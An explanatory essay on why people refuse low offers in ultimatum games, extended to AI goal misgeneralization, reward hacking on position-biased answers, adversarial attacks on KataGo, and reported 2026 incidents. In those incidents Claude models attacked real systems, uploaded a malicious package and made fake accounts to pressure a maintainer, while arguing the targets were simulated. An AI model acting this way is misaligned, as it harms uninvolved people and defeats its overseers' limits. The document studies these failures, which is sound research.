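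A third standard is the responder's own considered aims, meaning those they would keep after thinking calmly with the facts in view. By this standard, the same refusal can be right for one person and wrong for another. Someone who thinks it is worth $2 to stop a greedy proposer from leaving with $8 has done what they wanted by refusing. Someone who refused in the hope of a better offer has made a mistake, because no other offer will come. Someone who refused in a temper and regretted it an hour later has also made a mistake.

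### Anger as a preference

In Aumann's account, anger and pride lead people to follow the rule of refusing low offers. But someone who is angry at a greedy proposer usually wants the proposer to lose the money, and economists ordinarily count that as a preference, whatever its origin. Acting on it need not be a mistake just because it evolved for something else, any more than it is a mistake to act on sexual desire while using contraception.

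The best-known economic model of this kind of preference is a 1999 model of inequality aversion by Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt, which Akdeniz and van Veelen (2021) explain in *The evolution of morality and the role of commitment*. If a responder gets x and the proposer gets a larger amount y, the responder values the outcome at

x − α × (y − x),

where α measures how much the responder dislikes having less. If α is 2/3, accepting $2 out of $10 is worth 2 − 2/3 × 6 = −2. Refusing leaves both players with nothing and is worth 0, so this responder should refuse. An offer of $3 is worth 3 − 2/3 × 4 = 1/3, so the responder should accept it. A second number, β, measures how much a person dislikes having more than the other. Someone who is ahead and gives away $1 narrows the gap by $2, which is worthwhile if β is above 1/2.

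Fehr and Schmidt did not say how people's dislike of unequal payoffs evolved, so their model is compatible with the mismatch argument. A responder who has this dislike gets what they want by refusing $2, wherever the dislike came from.

However, people do not seem to have a fixed dislike of unequal amounts. Akdeniz and van Veelen cite experiments in which responders refused an unequal split less often if a computer had generated it. Responders also refused it less often when the proposer's only alternative was an even more unequal split than when the alternative was an equal one. The amounts were the same in each comparison, so the formula predicts the same refusals. These results count against the formula but not against preferences in general, because people may care about what a partner chose and what the alternatives were.

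Akdeniz and van Veelen also doubt that inequality aversion could have evolved in other games, such as the prisoner's dilemma, and then misfired in the ultimatum game. In models where people evolve to help relatives, how much they give up for someone depends on how closely the two are related, not on who is ahead. These models can produce generous or spiteful people, but not people who would help a partner when ahead and give something up to hurt the same partner when behind.

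This is a good objection to the idea that refusals are a by-product of kindness to relatives, but Aumann's explanation relies on repeated bargaining. Akdeniz and van Veelen reply that two people who take turns as proposer do almost as well when each takes everything on their own day as when they share equally every day, so they gain little by insisting on half. But many people bargain from the same side again and again, as tenants do with a landlord, and don't get a turn as proposer to make up for a bad deal.

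The preference view also has a weakness. If we infer what people want only from what they choose, no choice can count as a mistake, so we need other evidence of what players want.

### Explaining the mismatch to players

An experimenter could test whether refusing a low offer is an error or a preference by explaining the mismatch to players and seeing whether they change their minds. Before responders decide, the experimenter would tell half of them that people who refuse low offers in everyday life usually get better treatment later, that this cannot happen in the game, and that any urge to refuse may be a habit from ordinary bargaining. The others would read a text of the same length about something else. If the informed responders refused less often and were still content with their choice the next day, this would suggest that the uninformed ones were making a mistake by their own standards.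 If both groups refused equally often, this would suggest that refusing is a preference people keep even after learning where it may have come from.

Neither result would be conclusive. Informed responders might accept low offers because they think the experimenter wants them to. Frank, Gilovich and Regan (*Does Studying Economics Inhibit Cooperation?*, 1993) investigated whether exposure to the self-interest model used in economics changes how selfishly people behave. A student who becomes more selfish after an economics course may have noticed a mistake, or may have picked up a new idea of how sensible people behave. To check for such influences, the experimenter could give a third group an argument for refusing low offers, such as that greedy people should not profit from greed. If responders followed whichever text they had read, their choices would reveal little about their considered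 aims.

Responders might also keep refusing because they still feel insulted, whatever they have been told. Asking them to decide before they see an offer, and letting them revise the decision a day later, would reduce this problem.

Existing experiments only partly answer the question. Granulo and colleagues told players of a public goods game which strategy earned the most, but did not explain where an urge to contribute might come from. Contributions hardly changed. Buskens, Kovacic and colleagues (2023), in *Social preferences trump emotions in human responses to unfair offers*, made it clear to responders that refusing an offer could not benefit them later. Proposers chose between an equal split and an 80:20 split in their own favour. Partners changed after every game, and proposers learned only their total earnings, after all 48 games. Everyone knew this, so responders could not build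 a reputation for toughness or send a message by refusing.

Half of the games were impunity games, in which a responder who refuses gives up their own share but the proposer keeps the rest. Responders refused only 6.5 percent of unequal offers in these games, compared with 33.3 percent in the ultimatum game. Proposers did not know which game they were playing, so responders had no reason to expect fairer offers in one than in the other. Responders reported more anger about unequal offers in the impunity game, even though they refused fewer of them, and how much they frowned did not predict who would refuse.

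People who refuse mainly when refusing hurts the proposer seem to be pursuing an aim, not just venting anger. This favours the view that refusals express a preference, although a rule from daily life might also apply only when a refusal has some effect. Nobody suggested to these responders that their urge to refuse might not suit the situation, so we do not know how many would have changed their minds.

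Other experiments found many more refusals that hurt only the responder. In *The private rejection of unfair offers and emotional commitment* (2009), Yamagishi, Horita and colleagues report that 30 to 40 percent of responders refused unfair offers in impunity games, compared with 60 to 70 percent in the standard ultimatum game. The rate was similar when responders could not use a refusal to show the proposer their anger. *Rejection of unfair offers can be driven by negative emotions* (2012) argues that these experiments were not fully anonymous, so responders may have worried about their reputations. It still concludes, from results under stricter anonymity, that negative emotions can drive refusals. Buskens and colleagues point out that earlier studies often used preprogrammed offers or showed responders only unfair ones, so responders may have doubted that a refusal would leave the proposer's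 money untouched.

People who refuse an offer when doing so hurts only themselves can't be seeking equality or punishment, since refusing makes the outcome more unequal and leaves the proposer unharmed. They might still have a considered aim. *Expectations in the Ultimatum Game* suggests that they do not want to take part in an unfair interaction. *I'm Worth More than That* (Dunn, Makarova and colleagues, 2010) found that people with a more positive disposition, who tend to experience fewer negative feelings, refused more unfair offers. We would expect the opposite if refusals were mostly failures to control negative feelings.

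### The advantage of a bad temper

Refusing a low offer costs the responder money and may or may not satisfy them. The economist Robert Frank argued that a tendency to refuse can also be useful, because it changes what other people do beforehand. Prospect's *Virtue is a grace* illustrates this with a farmer whose neighbour lets cattle stray onto the farmer's land. If going to court would cost more than the damage, a calculating farmer will do nothing, and the neighbour has no reason to mend the fence. A farmer known for losing his temper over such things may never have to go to court, because the neighbour has a reason to keep the cattle in.

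Guilt can work in the same way. In *If Homo Economicus Could Choose His Own Utility Function* (1987), Frank observes that a blush can expose a liar, but that being known to blush is a great advantage in situations requiring trust. Collins (2012) explains in *Robert Frank's Passions Within Reason* that guilt restrains people from cheating, and anger makes them punish offences, when calculation favours the opposite. Frank calls such emotions commitment devices because they bind people to acts that will look unattractive when the time comes.

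Akdeniz and van Veelen apply this to an ultimatum game over four euros, with offers in whole euros. A selfish proposer who knows that the responder will accept anything offers nothing, or one euro at most. If the proposer knows that the responder will refuse less than two, the proposer offers two and keeps two, because a lower offer would earn the proposer nothing. The responder then never has to carry out the threat. Being committed to refusing low offers therefore benefits the responder, even though actually refusing one euro would leave the responder worse off than accepting it.

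Commitment can benefit both players in a trust game. Suppose a sender can keep three euros or pass them to a receiver, who then gets six. A sender who expects nothing back will keep the money, leaving the receiver with nothing. If the sender knows that guilt will make the receiver return four euros, the sender will pass the money. The sender then ends with four euros instead of three, and the receiver with two instead of none. Senders also prefer to deal with such receivers, but proposers in the ultimatum game prefer responders who seldom refuse, so a responder with a bad temper can lose partners.

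Unlike the mismatch argument, this account does not require people to meet again. A stranger who can tell that someone will refuse a bad deal may make a better offer the first time they meet. Fehr and Henrich's evidence that foragers dealt with strangers therefore does not count against this account.

### Why others must be able to see it

Commitment is useful only if other people can recognize it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a committed responder refuses any offer below $4, while another responder accepts anything. Proposers offer the first $4 and the second $1 when they can tell which one they face, and $2 when they cannot. If s is the chance that a proposer can tell, the committed responder earns 4s dollars on average, because they refuse the $2 offers. The other responder earns s + 2(1 − s) = 2 − s. The committed responder earns more if s is above 0.4. If s is 0.8, the committed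 responder earns $3.20 and the other earns $1.20.

In this example, the committed responder refuses only when the proposer has failed to see that they are committed, and every refusal loses them money. In an anonymous laboratory game, s is zero, so commitment brings no benefit there. The responder still has a reason to be committed if most dealings are face to face, because the disposition that makes them give up $2 in one game helps them get $4 elsewhere.

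A responder who was committed when visible but accepted $2 when hidden would do better still, earning $3.60 if s is 0.8. The commitment account must therefore explain why people cannot switch off their anger when nobody can see them. In their model of moral feelings, Kaplow and Shavell (2007) assume that society cannot instil a different level of guilt for every lie, so the same guilt must cover whole classes of acts. If anger also covers whole classes of acts, people who get angry at greedy partners they can see will also get angry at those they cannot. Proposers may also recognize a committed person by a sincerity or temper that someone who switched their anger on and off would lack.

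With this addition, Frank's account is close to the mismatch argument. In both, people have a disposition because it benefits them elsewhere, and it is too general to exclude the laboratory. Frank's account explains why the disposition is useful, but it does not show that refusing $2 in an anonymous game is useful.

When commitment is visible, people can also fake it. Impostors would do best by looking committed and then accepting whatever they were offered, but if there were too many of them, proposers would stop believing the signals. Akdeniz and van Veelen expect a permanent struggle between proposers, the truly committed and the impostors. They cite an experiment in which people who saw only photographs guessed better than chance who had refused an unfair offer, so appearance does seem to reveal something about commitment.

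In *Evolution and the ultimatum game* (2021), Akdeniz and van Veelen simulate a population in which proposers sometimes learn the smallest offer a responder will accept. As this becomes more likely, responders evolve to demand more. Proposers who know nothing about their partner also evolve to offer more, because low offers are more likely to be refused. Even a modest chance of learning a responder's minimum can therefore lead to sizable offers from proposers who don't learn it. The model doesn't explain why people settle near an equal split, though, because responders whose minimum is always known can keep raising it. Akdeniz and van Veelen suspect that proposers can resist this because they move first and can commit themselves more easily.

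They also compared several theories with the minimum offers that responders stated in eight studies. If responders were selfish and refused low offers only because such mistakes cost them little, a minimum of zero should be the most common and higher minimums increasingly rare. In fact, fewer responders set a minimum below 25 percent than between 25 and 50 percent. This counts against the explanation of refusals in Gale, Binmore and Samuelson's simulation, where refusing never benefits anyone. But it doesn't favour commitment over the mismatch argument, since refusing can also bring benefits in repeated dealings.

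### Committing to treat different games alike

People can also commit themselves by ignoring differences between situations. Heller and Winter give the example of a used-car seller who insists on the advertised price and says it is their principle never to bargain. Buyers who believe this stop trying to find out how badly the seller needs the money. In Mengel's and Samuelson's models, people treat different games alike because telling them apart takes effort, whereas Heller and Winter's players do so because of how others respond. These players may know that two games differ and still be bound to act the same way in both.

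In the model, each player first chooses which games to treat alike, and the other player sees this choice. Chance then selects a game, and both players act. In one example, the game is equally likely to be a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt. In both games, mutual cooperation earns each player 9 and mutual defection earns each player 1. A player who defects against a cooperator gets 9.5 in the prisoner's dilemma and 8.5 in the stag hunt.

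Players who tell the games apart defect in the prisoner's dilemma and earn 1 there. Even if they cooperate in the stag hunt and earn 9, they average only (1 + 9)/2 = 5. Players who treat the games as one can cooperate in both and average 9. Neither player gains by defecting in both games, because the extra 0.5 from the prisoner's dilemma cancels the 0.5 lost in the stag hunt. A player also gains nothing by openly starting to distinguish the games, because the partner would respond by defecting in both.

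Pooling is stable as long as the partner notices at least one in 35 attempts to distinguish the games. A player who distinguishes them unnoticed gains 0.5 half of the time, or 0.25 on average, while a player who is noticed loses 8.5 on average.

The model's explanation of the ultimatum game is much more fragile. Players divide a dollar. Half the time they play an ordinary ultimatum game, and half the time the responder can refuse the offer and make a final counter-offer. If both players treat these games alike, the proposer can offer 50 cents in each, and the responder accepts. A responder who secretly distinguishes them would get 50 cents in the ultimatum game and nearly the whole dollar in the other, for an average of about 75 cents. If the proposer notices, the responder gets nothing in the ultimatum game but still gets nearly the whole dollar in the other, so the average is about 50 cents,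 the same as when both players treat the games alike. The responder therefore risks nothing by distinguishing the games and gains whenever the proposer fails to notice, so treating them alike is stable only if the proposer always notices.

In Heller and Winter's model, if players can never see how their partners sort games, pooling games gives them no strategic advantage, and they play every game as act rationality recommends. To explain behaviour in an anonymous laboratory, Heller and Winter must assume that players bring a way of sorting games from dealings where such sorting is more visible. They therefore argue that researchers cannot judge laboratory behaviour without considering subjects' experience outside the laboratory.

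### Recognizing an exception

Suppose a responder who usually refuses bad offers realizes that this game really is anonymous and one-shot. Under act rationality, only the present choice matters. A responder who wants money should take the $2, and one who would rather give up $2 than let a greedy proposer keep $8 should refuse.

Rule rationality can lead to the same answer. If a responder who wants money can easily and reliably recognize such cases, the best available rule makes an exception for them, and following it also means taking the $2. A responder who refuses only because refusing is usually best ignores information that a better rule would use.

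The exception is risky if the responder might be wrong about the situation. In the earlier bargaining example, accepting the $20 is better only if the responder is more than two-thirds sure that the dealing is neither repeated nor observed. An experimenter's guarantee should normally justify that much confidence, but a stranger's promise that nobody will hear of it may not, especially since people who want to make an exception are easily persuaded that it is safe.

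Exceptions can also weaken the disposition itself. If accepting one insulting offer made the responder 1 percentage point less likely to refuse in each of the next hundred ordinary dealings, where refusing is worth $40 more than accepting, they would gain $20 now but lose, on average, 100 × 0.01 × $40 = $40 later. And if others can see that someone makes exceptions, they will ask for them. For example, buyers will tell a car seller who is known to make exceptions that their case is special.

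## AI models in situations unlike their training

The terms of the mismatch argument have close counterparts in machine learning. An AI model learns a policy, a mapping from inputs to actions, in one set of situations, and people then use it in others. The model may keep producing actions that scored well in training even where they no longer make sense.

| People in laboratory games | AI models |
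|---|---|
| Rule | Policy |
| Shaping distribution: the social dealings in which people acquired the rule | Training data and practice tasks |
| Payoff: money, goodwill or descendants | Training objective, such as a reward for each correct answer |
| Natural selection and learning | Repeated adjustment of the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output |
| Anonymous one-shot game | Out-of-distribution input: a situation absent from training, or almost so |

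The earlier formula for the best rule also applies to AI models, with reward in place of earnings and frequencies in training in place of those in social life. Two policies that differ only in a situation that never occurs in training get the same score, so the reward doesn't make training more likely to produce the one the developers want.

### Running past the coin

On an unfamiliar input, a trained agent may lose its competence. It may also stay competent but pursue the wrong goal, which researchers call goal misgeneralization. Langosco, Koch and colleagues gave the first experimental demonstrations in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021). They define an agent as misgeneralizing its goal if it earns little reward in the new setting and its actions are more probable if it is pursuing some goal than if it is not.

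In a well-known experiment, researchers trained an agent to play CoinRun, a simple video game. The agent starts at the left of a level, dodges enemies and obstacles, and earns 10 points for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agent still dodged obstacles skilfully but usually ran past the coin to the end of the level.

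On the training levels, "go right" and "go to the coin" both earn 10 points. If the coin lies elsewhere in 2 percent of levels, an agent that always misses it there averages 9.8 points. This small difference was enough to make agents trained with randomly placed coins in 2 percent of levels much more likely to pursue the coin. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a replication in which an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level learned to find them anywhere. The selective bargainer in the earlier example also earned only about 3 percent more than the one who always refused, but had to make an effort to tell the cases apart, whereas the CoinRun agent can see the coin on the screen.

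Another of Langosco and colleagues' games more closely resembles what the mismatch argument says about people. The agent collected keys and used them to open chests, and it earned points only for the chests. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth collecting. When the test reversed that ratio, the agent routinely collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests. It had come to pursue keys for their own sake. Langosco and colleagues compare this with human evolution, which selected for having descendants but produced people who care more about food and love.

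The distinction between competence and goals also applies to people playing laboratory games. Someone who contributes to a common pot because they misunderstand the payoffs has lost competence in an unfamiliar game. A responder who refuses $2 because the offer is insulting, knowing that refusal will gain them nothing, is competently pursuing a goal that evolution or experience instilled in other settings.

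Developers could also change the training objective. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) shows that maximizing average value on a fixed training distribution can produce goal misgeneralization, and proposes minimizing the largest expected regret instead. Regret is the difference between the best policy's reward and the reward of the policy being trained. "Go right" has a regret of 10 points on any level where it misses the coin, however rare such levels are, while "go to the coin" has none. The training procedure must still be able to produce those levels, and current versions of the method do not always prevent the problem.

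### Language models that choose option A

Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026), in *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, built a counterpart of CoinRun for language models. They turned mathematical word problems into four-option questions and rewarded models only for correct answers. They shuffled the options for some models, but for others the correct answer was always option A, so choosing A earned the same reward as solving the problem.

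On a multiple-choice test with shuffled options, the model Qwen2.5-1.5B got 67 percent right after ordinary training. After training on questions whose correct answer was always A, it chose A 99 percent of the time and got 26 percent right, about chance. Larger Qwen models mostly did not learn this shortcut, but size alone did not prevent it. Llama 3.1-8B, which is larger than several of the models tested, fell from 82 to 31 percent.

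Some models still worked out the right number in their written reasoning but then chose A anyway. In Qwen2.5-3B, an AI judge found this in 66 percent of test answers, while a stricter check of the final number in the reasoning found it in 19 percent, so the true rate is uncertain. After ordinary training, the judge found it in only 6 percent and the stricter check found it in none.

The habit also spread to unrelated questions. In one prompt with a harmful option and an honest one, the smaller Qwen model chose the harmful option in 84 percent of samples when that option was in position A and never when it was in position B. Someone who saw only the first version might conclude that training had given the model bad values, when it had learned to prefer position A.

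A model may also learn to treat identical tasks differently. In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) first taught a small model to imitate two characters about equally often. Alice answered questions labelled A and refused those labelled B, while Bob did the opposite. The questions were the same apart from the label. The researchers then rewarded correct answers to A questions only, and the model came to answer almost always as Alice. Its accuracy rose from 40 to 63 percent on A questions and fell from 40 percent to zero on B questions.

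The researchers built this failure in deliberately, so it does not show how often such failures arise naturally. Their mathematical model does show why reward alone cannot prevent them. If an AI model is a mixture of fixed policies, training eventually eliminates every policy that earns less than the best on the training tasks, whatever those policies do elsewhere. Among policies that tie for best, those that start with a larger share grow relative to the others. When "go right" and "go to the coin" earn the same reward in training, the AI model's initial inclinations can therefore decide which one prevails.

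*Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) links goal misgeneralization to the finding that training a language model on a narrow kind of material, such as harmful advice, can make it misbehave broadly. The training material in those cases is itself bad, whereas Mishra and colleagues' models learned their habit from correct answers.

### Where the comparison breaks down

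Developers can change a model's training data, train again and compare the results, as the CoinRun researchers did, but nobody can rerun human evolution with more strangers in it. Developers can also search the training data directly, whereas Fehr and Henrich had to infer the social life of early foragers from accounts of recent ones. Developers usually have an intended goal against which to judge a policy, so it is easier to say that a model has made an error than that a generous player in a dictator game has.

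Retraining does not always remove a learned fault. Mishra and colleagues continued training their biased models on shuffled answer options. Some recovered almost fully, but in two runs the smaller Qwen model still chose A for about 84 percent of questions on other subjects. Barzdukas and colleagues built a model that, after training on tasks dated 2026, improved on those tasks but still did badly on tasks dated 2027. Developers who test a retrained model only on the kind of task used to retrain it could miss both failures.

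Language models also differ from human subjects in having been trained on long descriptions of the ultimatum game, the prisoner's dilemma and decades of experimental results. An anonymous one-shot game that seems strange to a student may therefore be familiar to a model. A model that offers half of the money may be following a norm of fairness, or it may be continuing the text the way descriptions of the experiment usually go.

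Researchers can try to separate these possibilities by rewording a game while keeping its payoffs. Lorè and Heydari did this in 2024 with the prisoner's dilemma and three other games, describing them as dealings between friends or between countries, for example. The choices of GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, depended heavily on the description. In the same year, Mei and colleagues compared ChatGPT with human players in a set of classic games and found that it tended to be more altruistic and cooperative where it differed from the average person. In 2025, however, Akata and colleagues reported that GPT-4 kept defecting in repeated prisoner's dilemmas after its partner had defected once, though information about the partner could change its play. All these models are several generations old, so the results are a poor guide to how current ones would play.

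### Real systems that models called simulated

Laboratory players often act as though their choices had later consequences, even when the experimenter has made sure they have none. In cybersecurity tests that came to light in 2026, AI models did the reverse, acting as though their actions had no real consequences when they did. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, examined four such incidents in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026). The instructions told Claude that it had no internet access and asked it to break into a fictional company's system and retrieve a hidden piece of data. But a configuration error had left internet access on, and the models broke into real systems. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository, and 15 outside systems installed it.

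Anthropic had disclosed three of the incidents in July, after reviewing 141,006 test runs. At first it thought the models had attacked real targets because they believed the targets were part of the exercise. If so, their conduct suited the situation they thought they were in. By September, Anthropic had concluded that the models' reasoning was biased towards that belief.

The clearest evidence comes from a test in which separate copies of Mythos 5 saw each result from the incident on its own. They judged 79 percent of the results to come from real systems. During the incident, the model clearly treated what it saw as real in its written reasoning after only about 1 percent of its actions. It could evidently recognize the signs but seldom did so during the task.

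Anthropic also interrupted the record of the incident at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after the model settled on its plan, it acknowledged this possibility in up to 88 percent of answers. The figure later fell almost to zero, although the evidence that the systems were real had grown stronger.

A high base rate of simulations could justify some of this doubt. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 99 percent of a model's past tasks were simulated, and that a certain kind of clue is ten times as likely in a real environment as in a simulated one. After one such clue, the chance that the environment is real is only about 9 percent, but after three independent clues it is about 91 percent. A strong expectation of simulation can therefore justify discounting one clue, but hardly hundreds, unless the model has good reason to think that a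 single elaborate replica produced them all.

Error management implies that even a small chance of the target being real should have made the model cautious. If attacking a real system is 100 times as bad as failing an exercise, a model should stop once the chance that the system is real exceeds about 1 percent. In one replay, Mythos 5 put that chance at 5 percent. When the researchers asked why it was going ahead, it lowered its estimate to 1 to 2 percent or less and continued. Across many such exchanges, it stopped or scaled down its actions in only 7 percent.

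### Correcting the mistake

If a false belief caused the attacks, correcting it should prevent them. Anthropic tested this by replaying parts of the incident with edited evidence. In one test, Mythos 5 saw stronger signs that the system was real when it was about to commit to its plan. The share of replays in which it noted that the system might be real rose from about 11 to 88 percent, but it still went ahead in roughly 45 percent of replays, about as often as before. Only an unambiguous statement that the system was on the public internet stopped it from continuing by the original route, and in 22 percent of those replays it looked for a simulated way to carry out the same plan.

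In another incident, Claude Opus 4.7 came across a real company with almost the same name as the fictional one in its exercise. The model wrote that it had reached a real website, but it wrongly assumed that the exercise covered the company and almost never checked whether it had permission. It acted against the site close to 70 percent of the time, with or without a record showing that the business had existed for years. A notice that access was not permitted reduced this to about 23 percent, and an explicit prohibition from the user reduced it to zero.

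The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, had a similar incident in July 2026, though it had enabled internet access on purpose. Ciaran Martin, the founding head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that this case and the accidental ones shared a lack of monitoring. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 runs. In the worst of them, according to AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), the model submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer, who had nothing to do with the test, to accept it. AISI reports that no real-world harm resulted.

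Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed this incident for AISI in a simulator without internet access. They stopped the record just before the model submitted the code, then edited the model's summary of its earlier work. They added up to 16 details that stated or suggested that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the test and that the model was on the real internet. They then either let the model continue or asked it about the situation.

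With about four details added, Mythos 5 more often than not answered that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the exercise. But even with all 16 details, it continued the attack in all 25 replays. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still continued in 3 of 25.

These results are strong evidence that the model did not simply misunderstand the situation. It could give the right answer and still act as though the answer were different, much as players who say they believe they are anonymous still cooperate. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that training may have generalized differently to direct questions and to long, difficult tasks. The model would then respond one way when asked whether an act is harmful and another way when it is many steps into an assignment.

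The researchers also find signs of what they call motivated reasoning. When asked whether the maintainer was real, Mythos 5 often argued that the person was simulated because the project contained a file for an AI coding assistant, even though many human programmers use such assistants. All the clearly invalid arguments they found, from any model, favored the conclusion that the situation was a simulation, which would make the attack acceptable. If a model's pursuit of the task shapes its belief that the situation is simulated, that belief can't independently explain the attack.

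Anthropic's unambiguous statement worked and AISI's 16 details did not, possibly because of where the information appeared. When Anthropic inserted a reminder of the exercise's limits right before the model's next step, the model stopped in 90 percent of replays, compared with only 40 percent when the reminder came three steps earlier. AISI put its corrections in a summary that the model read before continuing for many steps, so the model's own activity may have outweighed them. The two replays also began from different incidents, and AISI's began later, when the attack was already under way.

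The replays have a weakness familiar from experiments with human subjects. The researchers told the model that its target was real, but in the replay it was simulated. A model that noticed this would have had good reason to disregard the correction. Järviniemi and colleagues think this does not undermine their main findings about Mythos 5, but they left GPT-6 Astra out of the main replay results because it was too aware of the simulation.

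### Newer models and the training behind them

Other models showed the same gap between answers and actions, though usually less often. In a separate set of 100 simulated scenarios, Järviniemi and colleagues measured how often models tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. Mythos 5 did so in 60 percent of runs and GPT-6 Astra in 32 percent. The later Claude models Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in 1 percent or less, and Claude Opus 5.5 never did.

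It is hard to tell how much of this improvement is real. The newer Claude models were much more likely to suspect that their conduct was being tested, a suspicion Mythos 5 mentioned in only 2 percent of runs. A model that behaves well because it has noticed the test may behave differently elsewhere, just as a player in the dictator game who gives money away in front of an experimenter may keep it at a bus stop.

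Anthropic could look for the origin of the behaviour in the training. Many of its training environments are simulations, and the company suspects that this inclines models to conclude they are in one whenever they are unsure. In about 0.025 percent of Mythos 5's training episodes, the model took reckless, dishonest or destructive actions and justified them by saying the environment was not real. The environment was in fact simulated, but the same policy does harm in a real one, which makes this a good candidate for a generalization error.

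However, such episodes became less common as training went on, so the reward does not seem to have encouraged them directly, and Anthropic found no definite cause. It had better evidence about a remedy, which was to train the model on tasks that are impossible to complete legitimately and that reward it only for accepting failure. Anthropic had left early versions of these tasks out of the final Mythos 5's training, partly because it suspected that they made the model lazy. When it later took a copy of the model from midway through training and trained it with more such tasks, the copy averaged 2.8 on a 10-point scale of biased reasoning, compared with 4.1 for the released model. Anthropic now considers leaving the tasks out a mistake.

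## Adversaries who construct the atypical situation

Some unusual situations exist because someone profits from the mistakes they cause. By contrast, nobody designed the 2026 cybersecurity tests to make AI models attack real companies, and economists who run an ultimatum game gain nothing when a responder refuses $2.

### Orchids and confidence tricks

Some orchids have flowers that look and smell like female bees. A male that tries to mate with one picks up pollen and delivers it to another flower that fools him. Aumann lists bees and orchids among his examples of rule rationality, presumably because a male that approaches anything resembling a female usually finds one. The orchid benefits from the bee's mistake, unlike an experimenter who moves nectar between artificial flowers. Orchids that fool more males leave more seeds, so over many generations selection makes the flowers better match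 the features that the male's rule relies on.

A choosier male would waste less time on flowers, but he would also ignore some real females. Missing a mate is far worse for him than wasting a few minutes, so even the best available rule may still lead him to mistake the orchid for a female.

Confidence tricksters deliberately exploit rules that work well in ordinary life, such as trusting people who have always repaid their debts. Suppose a man borrows $100 from a neighbour five times and each time repays it promptly with $5 on top. He then borrows $5,000 and disappears, having spent $25 to gain $5,000. He repaid the small loans so that the neighbour would trust him with the large one. Unlike an experimenter who tells players that a game is one-shot, the trickster hides the fact that there will be no further dealings after the last loan.

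### One failure in a million

Suppose an AI policy faces a million possible inputs, all equally common, and fails on one of them. In ordinary use it fails about once in a million times, and a developer who tests it on 10,000 random inputs has a 1 percent chance of finding the fault. Someone who knows the bad input can submit it repeatedly, and the policy will fail every time.

The average payoff is a poor measure of this danger. If the policy loses $100,000 on the bad input, which occurs about once in a million uses, and earns $1 on every other input, it still earns about 90 cents per use on average. With a loss of $900,000, it would still average about 10 cents. The average can stay positive despite such losses because it weights each one by its frequency, as the formula for the best rule does.

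An attacker who knows the bad input can make it occur more often. If each occurrence loses $100,000, the policy stops being profitable once more than about one use in 111,000 comes from such an attacker. If one use in 1,000 does, the policy loses an average of about $99 per use.

Attackers who do not know the bad input can search for it. Trying inputs at random would take about half a million attempts on average, but using near misses to guide the search can be much faster. If attackers have their own copy of the policy, they can search without the owner noticing.

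### Beating a superhuman Go program

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) carried out such a search against KataGo, the strongest publicly available program for the board game Go. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid, and each tries to surround more territory. A player captures a connected group of enemy stones by occupying all of its liberties, the empty points next to it.

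The Go program KataGo has a neural network that suggests moves and estimates each player's chance of winning. A search then plays out the promising moves to check them. The program learned by playing against itself, so the games that shaped it were between players with the same habits and blind spots.

The attacker was another neural network. It could run KataGo's network on any position but could not read the numbers inside it. Anyone who can run a copy of a program has this much access. The attacker started from random play and trained against progressively stronger fixed versions of KataGo. When it planned ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies.

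The attacker first learned to make KataGo pass too early. A game of Go ends when both players pass, and under the scoring rules KataGo used, a player gets no points for an area that still contains enemy stones. The attacker scattered stones in KataGo's territory and won 99.9 percent of games when KataGo played without search. Training the attacker took 0.13 percent of the computing power used to train KataGo.

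After the researchers stopped KataGo from passing too early, a new attacker exploited a more serious weakness. It leads KataGo to form a large ring of connected stones, then captures the whole ring. It won 97.3 percent of 1,000 games in which KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than the best human players. Training the attacker took about 14 percent of the computing power used to train KataGo.

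However, the attacker loses to human amateurs. It wins only against an opponent that misjudges rings, and amateurs see the danger and respond. A weaker player can therefore beat an expert by finding a kind of position that the expert misunderstands.

### Why KataGo misjudged rings

In a discussion of *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs*, Wu suggests why KataGo may misjudge ring-shaped groups. Its network passes information between neighbouring points on the board, and may have learned to count a group's liberties by passing running totals from stone to stone. This works when the group is a line or has branches, but in a ring the network can count the same liberties again as the totals go round. KataGo might then count six liberties for a ring that has three, and leave it undefended.

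Counting correctly would require the network to track which stones it had already counted, which is harder to learn. Wu estimates that large, vulnerable rings occur in fewer than 0.1 percent of ordinary games, so the simpler method almost always works. As in Samuelson's models, a finer distinction was not worth the extra difficulty. Wu was more than 70 percent confident that this explanation was broadly right. In support, he notes that KataGo usually judges a position correctly once someone edits it to break the ring, even if the group inside remains surrounded.

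Self-play can miss such a weakness, even though the opponent always plays to win and an idealized form of self-play converges to a Nash equilibrium, which no opponent can exploit. A copy of KataGo also misjudges rings, so it has no reason to aim for them, and KataGo doesn't learn to resist an attack it never meets.

Wu, posting as lightvector, recalls in *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI* that people first noticed the weakness around 2020 or 2021 and that other Go programs shared it. As far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had used it to win games before their attacker did. The error affected fewer than one game in a thousand and hardly mattered for years, until an opponent that aimed for it won nearly every game.

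### A trick that people could learn

Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the research team, studied the attacker's games and then used the method without a computer's help. He won more than 90 percent of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public Go server. He also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start. A human professional with that advantage would almost never lose to anyone. Others have since used ring attacks to beat several more leading programs.

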